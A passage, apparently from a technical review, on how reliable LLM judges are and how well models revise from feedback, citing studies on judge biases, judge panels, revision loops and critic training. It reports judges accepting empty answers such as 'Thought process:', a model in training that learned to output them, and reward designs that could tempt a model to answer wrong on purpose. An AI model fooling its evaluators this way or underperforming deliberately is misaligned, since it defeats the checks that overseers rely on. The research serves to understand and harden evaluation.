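
A judge may also favour models trained on text it generated, a bias researchers call *preference leakage*. A judge from a different model family than the reviser can still have this bias, so it helps to check which model generated the reviser's training data.

### Empty phrases and shared surface cues

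Some judges accept responses that contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave judges a question, the reference answer and a response such as a single colon or the words "Thought process:". On one set of general questions, GPT-4o accepted "Thought process:" as correct 28.9% of the time and Llama-3-70B 73.0% of the time. Claude 4 accepted none of the empty responses more than 4.1% of the time on that set. The researchers noticed the problem when a model in training began to produce little except such responses.

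Adding 20,000 opening sentences from model answers, labelled as incorrect, to the training data of two smaller judges largely stopped them from accepting empty answers. Step-by-step reasoning and majority voting did not reliably help. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but checking a judge by sending it a few dozen empty answers costs almost nothing.

More often, an answer has content but the judges respond to its appearance. In one example from *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026), a model wrote a pitch to investors for a company offering paid school tutoring in China. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 4.5 Opus 9.3. Both praised its confident projections and professional tone, but neither mentioned that China had banned this kind of business in 2021. When the judges had to write down background knowledge on the subject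 before scoring, Claude's score fell to 6.5, but Gemini's stayed at 9.9.

Three judges ranked 32 models almost identically across 100 writing tasks, with a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual answers, which a revision loop depends on, had a correlation of only 0.72. Much of the agreement came from using the same checklist, since the correlation was about 0.24 when each judge wrote its own. Song and colleagues found that judges usually agreed less when they wrote down knowledge first, and take this as evidence that the judges had been relying on shared surface cues. The change of criteria may explain some of the drop, but the pitch shows that judges can agree and all be wrong.

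### What benchmark scores can tell

Public benchmarks help rule out weak judges. In RewardBench, a judge chooses the better of two answers, and in RewardBench 2, it picks the one good answer among four. RM-Bench varies the style of the answers, and JudgeBench focuses on difficult reasoning. The table gives the percentages of correct choices reported in *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026).

| Judge | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
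|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.8 | 67.5 | 67.6 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 86.8 | 73.2 | 72.6 | 61.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | 97.6 | 87.6 | 92.3 | 76.4 |

Qwen3-32B scores well on RewardBench but not far above chance on JudgeBench. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, even GPT-6 chose correctly on 75% of 100 sampled RewardBench 2 prompts, with a confidence interval from 66% to 83%.

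A judge that ranks high on one benchmark may not do so on another task. Yang and colleagues tested judges on three sets of paired answers, and a different judge came first on each. A newer MiniMax model was not reliably better than its predecessor on any of the sets, so a team should repeat its own tests before replacing a judge.

Skywork-Reward, the best judge in the table, is a *reward model*. It returns only a score, without a critique, so a reviser would not learn from it what to change.

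### Judging well and critiquing usefully

A judge can pick the better of two answers for a poor reason. If wrong answers tend to sound hesitant, a judge that prefers confident answers will often choose correctly, but a critique based on that preference would tell the reviser to sound more confident. A useful critique has to identify a real fault and describe it well enough for the reviser to fix it.

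Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, tested both abilities in 10 judges, using 8 answering models. Their benchmark, JETTS, covers mathematics, programming and following instructions. For *reranking*, the judge picked one of ten answers by the same model. A score of 0 means its choices were no better than the model's default answer, and 1 means it always found the best of the ten. For revision, the model could revise its default answer up to nine times using the judge's critiques, and the judge then picked from all the versions.

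The best judge scored 0.177 at reranking, ahead of the best reward model at 0.113. Most of the gains were on instruction-following and mathematics tasks, while the judges generally made programming results worse. On two sets of mathematical problems, no judge reliably beat choosing the most common answer.

The judges' critiques did worse. Zhou and colleagues divided the result after revision by the result from the default answer or from reranking, whichever was better, so a ratio above 1 would mean that revision was worth doing. The six judges that could write critiques all had ratios below 1, from 0.941 to 0.996. One of them, SFR-Judge 70B, was nearly the best at reranking, with a score of 0.171, but its ratio for revision was only 0.951.

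The researchers read over 100 of these revisions and found two main problems. Judges praised wrong answers for being easy to follow, so the reviser left the mistakes in. Judges also criticized minor style issues in correct answers, and some of the resulting changes made those answers wrong.

This comparison is demanding because revision had to beat choosing among ten separate answers. In the previous section, the judges' feedback raised checklist scores in every case, but the revised answers were compared with a single first answer. The JETTS judges and answering models are also old, and some of the failures may have come from models that were bad at using feedback. A newer result is similar, though. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a solver for visual puzzles in which a judge compares the full reasoning behind up to 29 candidate answers.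 Selecting answers with the judge solved seven more puzzles than a majority vote did, while repeated revision made results worse by reducing the variety of ideas.

If a judge will write critiques, the team should therefore also have people mark whether each complaint in a sample describes a real fault, and measure the correction and corruption rates with the actual reviser.

### Panels of judges

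A panel seems an obvious remedy, since several judges should rarely make the same mistake. In practice they often do. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared them with the majority of 100 people. If the judges' errors have an average correlation φ, a panel of k judges is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

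independent votes. With φ at 0.391, nine judges are worth 2.2, and no number of similar judges could exceed 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered little of what the panel lost through its shared errors.

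Panels of judges work in some settings. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product information for online shops, 21 combinations of judge and prompt were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they beat every single judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family to the panel helps more than adding a new prompt. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of five families was at least as accurate as its members and reduced self-preference without eliminating it. If labels show that one judge is clearly the best, using it alone is probably better. Otherwise, three judges from different families give most of the benefit of a panel.

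Asking the same judge several times adds even less. The smallest judge tested by Yang and colleagues was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. If the judge in the worked example had to confirm each complaint in a second call, and the errors in the two calls were independent, the share of complaints that are false would fall from 41% to 8%. With an error correlation of 0.7, about what Yang and colleagues measured for the MiniMax judges, it would fall only to 35%. A second call that examines just the proposed fault, as in OSVerify, may do better than repeating the same call.

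### Other remedies

Choosing a judge from a different family than the answering model avoids most self-preference but does not make the judge's other errors independent. Lukassen and colleagues found that decision models and language models changed their verdicts on largely the same prompts.

Reference answers give the judge something to compare with, and they helped a small Gemini model check proofs in *TCS-BENCH*. But a judge that is given a reference answer still needs testing, because the judges that accepted "Thought process:" were given one too.

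Tools help most clearly where a program can settle the question. Pombal and colleagues also had their judges check simple instructions such as "no commas", which a short program can check without error. The judges were right only 81% to 91% of the time. Programs can also check the judge's evidence. *SoK* requires the judge to quote the passage behind each verdict and has a program confirm that the quotation exists. If it doesn't, the system runs the judge again or asks a person instead of marking the answer down.

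Abstention means letting the judge pass a doubtful case to a stronger judge or a person. This filters out close calls but not the mistakes a judge makes with high confidence. In most of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, irrelevant changes reversed 30% of the verdicts to which decision models assigned a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. The exceptions were emotional tone and invented citations, which reversed even confident verdicts. The probabilities can also be very inaccurate. One decision model, Solar Decide, assigned its verdicts an average probability of 90% but was right only 67% of the time.

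Human spot checks can catch those, provided that they cover passes as well as complaints, because reviewing only complaints can't reveal the faults the judge missed. In the worked example, a reviewer would find about 41 false complaints in 100 complaints and about 4 missed faults in 100 passes. Statistical correction can reduce the number of human labels needed, but Kohli cites a proof that it can't cut that number by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it assesses.

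## Getting the model to act on the feedback

A revision can fail because the critique is wrong or because the model fails to follow a correct critique. A better judge fixes only the first problem. Kamoi and colleagues concluded in 2024 that models could revise well given reliable feedback, which would make the second problem rare. Later experiments tested this by making the feedback as good as possible and counting the remaining failures.

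### Revising with exact feedback

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu et al., 2026) uses writing tasks that a program can check completely. Length tasks require an exact word count and certain words or phrases. Word tasks require particular words, sometimes at fixed positions or at the ends of sentences. Sentence tasks set the number of sentences and either forbid some words or limit the length of each sentence. If a draft has 112 words instead of the required 100, the program reports both counts, the number of words to cut and any missing required phrases. It reports every violation and uses the same rules to decide whether the text passes, so wrong or incomplete feedback cannot cause a failure.

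Each of 19 models attempted 480 tasks of each kind, with up to eight revisions per draft. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of seven of these models completed.

| Model | Length, first draft | Length, after revision | Words | Sentences | Mean after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
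| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 88.1 | 42.9 | 86.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

The strongest models almost always succeeded, and on the length tasks they needed the feedback to do so. Among the other models, size and age are poor predictors of success. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, did slightly better on average than Llama 3.1 70B and at least as well as three systems from 2026.

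The differences do not come from the first drafts, since they remained when several small models revised identical drafts on 240 of the length tasks. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B's drafts, Llama succeeded 76.2% of the time, Gemma 2 9B 33.8%, Qwen3 14B 17.1% and GLM-4 9B 12.9%. When Llama revised the other three models' drafts, it succeeded 81% to 85% of the time, while those models succeeded 8% to 25% of the time on their own drafts.

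Some models respond to a correct request with the wrong amount of change. A separate test used a fixed draft and varied how many words the model was asked to add or remove. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged, whether it was asked to remove up to 10 words or add up to 20. Qwen3 32B could remove too many words when asked to cut and add too few when asked to expand.

The model also repeated an earlier draft exactly in 85% of the failed length runs, 79% of the failed word runs and 90% of the failed sentence runs. Between 49% and 71% of failures, depending on the kind of task, ended with the same draft three times in a row. Among length tasks still unsolved after four revisions, those with more repetition were much less likely to succeed later, even after adjusting for how far the draft was from its target. This does not prove that repetition causes failure, but a repeated draft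 is a useful warning sign and is easy to detect.

### Hints on reasoning problems

An earlier study, *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), found that even good feedback left many errors uncorrected. GPT-4.1 mini received the correct answer to each problem, and the full solution where one existed, then wrote hints for a second model without revealing the answer. The second model had up to 10 rounds to get the problem right. The five models tested in this role were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking.

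Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below the level the models would have reached if they had used all the feedback. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, even the best models stayed 15 to 25 points below that level. o4-mini classified the errors that the two Claude models never corrected and attributed between 62.8% and 100% of them, depending on the test, to failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of a sample of its classifications.

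The researchers could not find out why some errors persisted. The models' confidence, their likely familiarity with the subject and the number of reasoning steps did not predict which errors would. Different models got stuck on different questions, which suggests that when one model is stuck, passing the question to another may help.

These models are now old, and the results with exact feedback show that the best models of 2026 can follow precise corrections almost without fail. Those results are not a direct retest, because an instruction to remove 12 words is complete, while a hint about a competition problem leaves the model to work out the rest of the argument. They do show that failure to use feedback is not a fixed limit of language models. It varies enormously between models, so it is worth measuring before choosing one.

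### Measuring how well a model uses feedback

Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, propose a measure for this purpose. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in K independent attempts. Seq@K is the share it solves within K attempts when each new attempt follows feedback on the previous ones. Pass@K therefore measures resampling, and Seq@K measures revision. The first attempt is essentially the same in both, so the value of feedback shows up in a comparison of two gains:

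Seq@K − Seq@1 and Pass@K − Pass@1

Across 26 combinations of model and benchmark, the gain from extra tries and the gain from feedback had a correlation of −0.08, so how much a model benefits from extra tries does little to predict how much it benefits from feedback. On 30 instruction-following tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score of seven models when given five tries without feedback (Pass@5), at 50%, but it reached 100% when given feedback between tries (Seq@5).

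This matters when choosing a model for a revision loop. In one test, Yen and colleagues picked the best of four models on 10 programming tasks, then ran it with feedback on other tasks. The models picked by Pass@5 solved an average of 70.8% of the new tasks, and those picked by Seq@3 solved 96.8%. Selecting by Seq@3 also cost about a fifth less, with at most three attempts per task instead of five.

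Yen and colleagues also used Claude Opus 5.5 to compare 842 revisions with the feedback they were meant to address. Of these, 44% met every request, 34% met some requests at least partly and 22% met none. A second model gave the same label in 80% of a sample, so the shares are approximate.

In the programming tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to the previous attempt, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and none for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. In one task, the tests called a function named `any_account_below_zero`. The task description didn't include that name, but the error report did. The explanation in Qwen's fourth attempt mentioned the mismatch, but the code kept the old name, and the fifth attempt was identical to the first. Sonnet renamed the function and passed on its second attempt.

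A revision can also make every requested change and still fail because it breaks something that was right before. GPT-5.2 was given material for a podcast to review, and its review had to meet 18 requirements. Its first four attempts failed four, three, two and then one. The fifth attempt added the last missing item, a warning about a damaging generalisation, but it also proposed rewrites for content that it should have left for someone else to handle. The third and fourth attempts had not made that mistake, and the run ended without a passing answer.

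A loop should therefore recheck the whole checklist after each revision, as with a test suite. Telling the model which requirements its answer already meets also seems sensible, though Yen and colleagues did not test this.

### How specific the feedback should be

More specific feedback usually helps, but how much it helps depends on the model. Yen and colleagues gave four models five attempts at each of 40 programming tasks. The models either started over each time, were told only that the code had failed, or were given up to two failed tests with the expected and actual results. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

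| Model | Fresh attempts | Told only "failed" | Shown failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0 | 33.3 | 89.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2 | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5 | 32.5 | 45.8 |

A verdict alone was enough for Sonnet to find many of its own mistakes, but it made little or no difference to DeepSeek and Qwen. Seeing the tests helped all four models. Some of that gain may come from fitting the code to the visible tests, which also determined whether the program passed.

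A bare verdict can also fail on multiple-choice questions, where it should be most useful. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, told five models which of their answers to a four-option mathematics test were wrong. Guessing among the other three options would correct a third of these answers. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%, but Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large did worse than guessing, correcting only 17%.

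Whether the critic has the standard matters most for answers without a mechanical test. Yen and colleagues tested five models on 30 tasks each, and every answer had to satisfy a detailed checklist. They took the criteria that the first attempt failed and measured how many the best later attempt met.

| What the model received | Failed criteria repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing (resampling) | 36.5% |
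| Earlier answers and a notice that they had failed | 34.4% |
| A critique from a model without the checklist | 36.8% |
| A critique from a model with the checklist | 73.8% |

A critic without the checklist was no better on average than resampling the answer. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 42% of failed criteria with this critic and 31% by resampling, but Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 26% with it and 37% by resampling. The critic with the checklist roughly doubled the repairs for every model. For two of the five models, the critics with and without the checklist also gave feedback in different styles, but this cannot explain the similar gains for the other three.

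In everyday use, nobody has the checklist the user will judge the answer by. Results from a loop that relies on a critic's general sense of quality should therefore be closer to 37% than to 74%. Even 37% is on the high side, because the researchers used the true checklist to choose the best later attempt. Asking the user or an expert for the criteria is a better use of effort than more rounds of critique, since a model could follow a critique perfectly and still not improve the answer if the critique was based on the wrong criteria.

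A general direction is worth stating even when nothing more specific is known. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) compared vague requests such as "improve it" with specific ones over 12 turns. Asking for practical ideas made ideas more feasible, and asking for readable code kept code more readable. With vague requests, answers often stopped improving or went from correct to wrong. The experiment exaggerates the damage because the model saw only its latest output, not the original task. Claude Sonnet 4's code passed the tests up to 90% of the time on the first turn, but the strongest models' pass rates often fell close to zero by the fourth.

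### When the feedback is wrong

Real judges make false complaints, and a model that follows every instruction will follow those too. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (Tu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme case in which the feedback was always "correct" or always "incorrect", regardless of the answer. The table compares the results with those from the models' own feedback.

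| Feedback | GPT-5 mini, AIME 2025 | o4-mini, AIME 2025 | GPT-5 mini, GPQA | o4-mini, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 93.3 | 91.1 | 79.9 | 78.8 |
| Always "correct" | 90.0 | 73.3 | 79.3 | 75.8 |
| Always "incorrect" | 91.7 | 83.3 | 79.3 | 72.7 |

Tu and colleagues conclude that models, especially stronger ones, are robust to misleading feedback. GPT-5 mini does look robust here, but each figure is the best of 20 rounds. In real use, there would be no way to know which round was best, and the researchers report that accuracy first dropped and later recovered. A constant message is also easier to disregard than a detailed, plausible complaint about a nonexistent fault. The results therefore do not show that a loop can tolerate an unreliable judge.

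A critic weaker than the reviser can limit the gain. On a set of olympiad problems, GPT-5 reached 82.8% when told only whether its answers were right, but 74.5% with critiques from GPT-5 mini. On the easier AIME problems, GPT-5 did slightly better with the critiques (93.3% against 92.2%), a difference of about one correct answer in 90 attempts. On questions that required searching a collection of documents, most models did worse with their own feedback than with none, since a model cannot find a missing fact by reflecting on its answer.

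### When the model revises its own draft

Judges tend to favour their own text, so a model might also be less likely to accept changes to its own drafts. Guey and Bougault (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, using drafts that broke a checkable instruction, such as to write only in capital letters. For each of 85 drafts, they found an edit that fixed the fault without breaking another instruction, and confirmed this with a program. They then asked both the model that had written the draft, in the same conversation, and a different model, in a new conversation, whether to accept the edit.

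The models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of these valid fixes, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that models defend their own drafts. The study used four mid-range models and simple instructions, and it could have missed a bias of several percentage points. Matters of style or argument, where self-preference in judging is strongest, remain untested.

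The authors cited a fault in the edit in 38 of their 39 rejections. One author objected that adding a required name would spoil a limerick's rhyme scheme, which the program did not check. Letting the reviser decline a change and give a reason may therefore catch some harmful corrections, but a team would need to check that the reviser does not also use this option to ignore valid ones.

The comparison with identical drafts in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* gives slight evidence for the opposite. Each of the four models succeeded more often on another model's drafts than on its own, by 1 to 9 points. However, the experiment was not designed to test the effect of authorship, and the drafts may have differed in difficulty. A second model is worth trying as the reviser mainly if it is better at using feedback.

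### What history to keep

Including earlier attempts in the prompt can help a model avoid repeating a mistake, but it can also make the same mistake more likely. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that a wrong attempt biases later reasoning towards the same errors, even if the prompt marks it as wrong.

Summarising the history is a risky compromise. When Yen and colleagues replaced the earlier attempts with a summary, success fell by 14.4 points on medical conversations, 7.2 on research reports and 6.1 on the checklist tasks described above, but hardly changed on programming or instruction-following. Tu and colleagues also found that two methods of compressing the history did worse than keeping it all. On a set of programming tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 57.8% with the full history, and 51.6% and 54.7% with the compressed versions. A summary probably drops details that the next revision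 has to preserve.

Deleting the history can stop a model from repeating itself, but often not for long. Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested this on length tasks where Llama 3.1 8B or GLM-4 9B had returned to an earlier draft. They kept only the task, the current draft and the feedback on it, which made the next draft 42 to 49 percentage points more likely to be new. The final success rate rose by only 10.8 points for Llama and 5.0 for GLM, and most runs still failed. With other models and tasks, removing the history sometimes made repetition more likely.

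The evidence supports keeping the full history by default, at least for answers with many requirements, and removing it when the model starts repeating itself. Lean proofs are a partial exception, since the prover described earlier worked well with only its latest failed proof and the error messages. The history may add less when the model already has a complete proof and an exact error message.

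### Revising or starting again

Starting again avoids the influence of a bad first attempt but discards whatever was good in it. As with formal proofs, revising is the better use of a model call when it is more likely to succeed than a fresh attempt.

The round-by-round results on the length tasks show how the choice between revising and starting again can change during a run. GPT-5.6 Sol's first drafts passed 5.2% of the time. Its first revision fixed 29% of the failures and its fourth fixed about 75% of those that remained, so starting again would have been wasteful. Qwen3 14B's first drafts passed 2.3% of the time. Each of its first three revisions fixed 3% to 4% of the remaining failures, but the fifth to eighth each fixed less than 1%. By then a fresh draft would probably have been better, though the unsolved tasks may also have been harder than average for fresh drafts.

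*Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) applies this idea to mathematics problems. The model revises several answers until they stop changing, then spends the remaining compute on new ones. Revising the initial answers added at most 2.5 points of accuracy, while the new answers added 3.0 to 6.0. A simpler loop that kept revising with random variation did much worse. Its accuracy on one benchmark fell from 79.3% to 59.0% as it used more compute, and it made more right answers wrong than it corrected wrong ones.

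The number of attempts matters as well. *ReAPO* (2026) had a small Qwen model attempt competition problems either independently or in pairs, where the model was told that its first attempt had failed before it made the second. Independent attempts did slightly better when there were only a few. With many attempts, the pairs matched the success rate of 2,048 independent attempts using about 1.7 times fewer. This result comes from one small model and depends on a verifier that can identify wrong answers.

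A middle course is to let the model revise but reject answers that have already proved wrong. *Feedback Friction* generated 25 new answers in each round, discarded any whose final result had already proved wrong, and picked one of the rest at random. This raised accuracy on every task tested, but accuracy still fell short of the target. Adding randomness without discarding repeats barely helped.

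When feedback is specific and reliable, it makes sense to revise first and start again if a draft repeats or the failures stop decreasing. When the feedback is only a verdict, the choice depends on the model, and a small test of both methods will show which works better. If the critic does not know the criteria, resampling takes less compute and on average did just as well as revising.

### When to stop and which version to keep

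*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) points out that a fixed number of rounds wastes calls on easy tasks, may cut off hard ones, and ignores whether several drafts in a row have the same meaning. It proposes measuring the difference in meaning between successive drafts and stopping when that difference becomes small.

When a model is polishing prose, counting its edits may be enough to decide when to stop. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), GPT-5.5 repeatedly revised the abstracts of conference papers, and most of the changes came in the first few rounds. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) found that quality gains shrank with each round while costs rose steadily. A stopping rule that used the same threshold in every round consistently beat running a fixed number of rounds.

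However, many of the failed runs with exact feedback ended in a stable draft that still broke the rules. Stability is therefore a reason to stop revising, but not to accept the answer. If the answer still fails a reliable check, the next step should be a fresh attempt, a different model or a person.

The model also should not decide alone when it has finished. Lee and colleagues found that most models tested on *RefineBench* stopped improving their own answers after three or four turns, although most of the answers still had faults. Longer reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores but did not make additional turns much more useful.

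The right limit on rounds varies by task. With exact feedback, scores on the sentence tasks rose little after the fourth revision, but DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 29 points on the length tasks between the fourth and the eighth. When the researchers continued 144 failed runs to as many as 32 revisions, only 12 succeeded, and 10 of those were Llama 3.1 8B's. A limit of about four rounds is a reasonable starting point, with more for tasks where tests show that late revisions still succeed.

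Once a reliable check accepts an answer, the loop should keep it without asking the model again. Tao and colleagues found that models changed up to 3% of their right answers even when told that those answers were correct. If every version fails, the loop should return the one with the fewest or least serious failures. A new version should replace an old one only if it fixes at least one fault and breaks nothing that was right, which is Guey and Bougault's test for a valid edit. This rule may be too strict when two requirements conflict, and then the choice has to depend on their weights.

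Keeping the first answer makes the most sense when a revision would add no new information. Tao and colleagues asked five models to reconsider their answers without feedback. On the mathematics test, accuracy barely changed. When the models estimated the star ratings of film reviews, all five became less accurate, with errors up to 29% larger on the researchers' measure. Wording the request more neutrally reduced the harm but did not remove it. Tu and colleagues report more encouraging results, with an average of 71.0% when models used their own feedback and 66.8% when they made repeated attempts without feedback. Those scores again come from the best of 20 rounds, so they show that better answers appeared in some rounds but not that a revision loop could have identified them.

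## Training critics and revisers

Training can also improve how well a model critiques or revises. Tayal and colleagues' survey orders the training methods by how much of a critique they keep, from those that train on its full text to those that reduce it to a single number. The methods also differ in what they reward, and a model can take a different shortcut to earn each reward.

### Imitating revised answers

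The simplest method is to collect good revisions and train a model to reproduce them, which is a form of *supervised fine-tuning*. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used this method to make an assistant less harmful. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which would explain how to hack into a neighbour's wifi when asked. The model critiqued its answer using one of 16 written principles, chosen at random, and rewrote it. It did this four times for each of 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

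A second model then learned to give the revised answers without seeing the first answers or the critiques. Training only on the revised answers could have made it harmless but useless, so Bai and colleagues also trained it on the original assistant's answers to 135,296 ordinary requests.

The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. Small models revised better with a critique, while large models did about as well without one when told to remove the harmful content.

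In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers using similar principles, and the reward for reinforcement learning was based on its choices. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than the imitating model and than assistants trained on human feedback. Too much of this training made the assistant add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", an early case of over-optimisation.

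### Rewarding a right second answer

*Constitutional AI* trained a model to give the improved answer on its first attempt. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found, using Gemini 1.5 Flash, that imitation works less well for teaching a model to revise. The model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it tried again after a message that there might be an error.

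Kumar and colleagues trained a model on pairs of a wrong answer followed by a right one, and its second answers scored slightly higher than its first, 54.2% against 52.4%. They then added pairs in which both answers were right, to discourage unnecessary changes. This discouraged useful changes too, and the model did not correct any wrong answers or make any right answers wrong, so its first and second answers both scored 55.0%.

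Training on pairs of initial and corrected answers had two problems. The pairs contained the original model's mistakes, but the trained model made different ones, which it was worse at correcting. The model could also do well in training by giving its best answer first and hardly changing it. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second answer solved only the first problem.

Their method, SCoRe, therefore has two stages. The first rewards right second answers while keeping the first answers close to the original model's. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus:

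α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, ideally above 1. If α is 2, correcting a mistake adds 2, changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts 2, and repeating a right answer adds nothing.

The bonus gives the model an incentive to get the first answer wrong on purpose, because a wrong answer followed by a right one earns a total reward of 3, while two right answers earn only 2. The model doesn't seem to have done this, since first-answer accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus.

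With SCoRe, accuracy rose from 60.0% on the first answer to 64.4% on the second. The model mainly learned to leave right answers alone. The published counts imply that, compared with the untrained model, the corruption rate (right answers made wrong) fell from 30% to 2%, while the correction rate (wrong answers made right) rose from about 10% to 15%.

The fairest comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers, which reached 61.8% on the first try. SCoRe's second answer scored 2.6 points higher, a difference of 13 problems out of 500. Revision also helped when the final answer was chosen by majority vote among 32 solutions per problem. Using half of the solutions for revisions gained 10.5 points, compared with 7.4 for 32 fresh attempts.

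### Rewarding a critique for the fix it leads to

SCoRe's model rewrites its answer without first writing a critique. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a separate critic, called CTRL, on 18,820 programming problems with tests. First, the model Qwen2.5-Coder wrote critiques while it could see the test results, then learned to write similar critiques without them. This made it better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones, but following its advice broke almost as many programs as it fixed.

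The next stage trained the critic with reinforcement learning. Another copy of Qwen2.5-Coder, which stayed unchanged, used each critique to revise the program. The critic's reward was 1 if the revised program passed every test and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the critic reads the faulty median function from the first section, which returns 3 instead of 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. The critic writes four critiques, and the reviser follows each one separately.

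| Critique | Revised result for 1, 2, 3, 4 | Reward | Relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the two middle elements when the length is even | 2.5 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Handle the empty list | 3 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Use the lower of the two middle elements | 2 | 0 | −0.58 |
| The program is correct | 3 | 0 | −0.58 |

Each critique's relative reward is its reward minus the group's mean (0.25), divided by the group's standard deviation (0.43). Training makes the first critique more likely and the others less likely.

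The second critique may describe a real fault, but it gets no reward because the program still fails. This discourages critiques that sound sensible but do not lead to a working program. It does less to discourage false complaints, because the critic loses no reward for criticizing a correct program unless the reviser then breaks it. A critique that explains the fault also gets the same reward as one that dictates the finished code, if the program then works.

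The table gives the percentage of problems solved after one revision. The critics could not see any test results.

| Program by | Critic | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | None | 7.9 | 30.5 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.4 | 32.1 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | GPT-4o | 10.7 | 32.3 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | CTRL | 11.8 | 33.2 | 78.8 |
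| GPT-4o | None | 20.6 | 32.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 20.2 | 35.4 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 21.0 | 34.8 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | CTRL | 23.0 | 33.4 | 77.8 |

CTRL helped most on CodeContests, the hardest set, where five rounds raised Qwen2.5-Coder's score to 16.2%. It also helped GPT-4o there, even though GPT-4o was the stronger coding model and was not used in the training. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o did better with the untrained critic than with CTRL.

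Qwen2.5-Coder, with no training as a critic but with access to the test results, also reached 11.8% on CodeContests and did not break any correct programs. One round with CTRL therefore worked about as well as one round of ordinary critique with tests, so a trained critic is most useful when no tests are available. If there are tests, the obvious first step is to show the critic their results.

### Putting critiques inside reinforcement learning

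A model trained by reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. *Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that after such training, Qwen2.5-7B still failed all four attempts on 29% of its training questions. When given step-by-step critiques, it produced a correct revision for 55% of those questions, compared with 7% when told only that its answers were wrong.

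One method uses critiques to obtain correct answers to train on. The model attempts a mathematics problem several times, and if every attempt is wrong, a critic explains the mistakes and the model revises. The model then trains on the original attempts plus a few of the revisions, preferably correct ones. The number of revisions is kept small because too many unfamiliar ones could destabilise training. Training also gives more weight to the parts of a revision that the model would have been unlikely to write without help.

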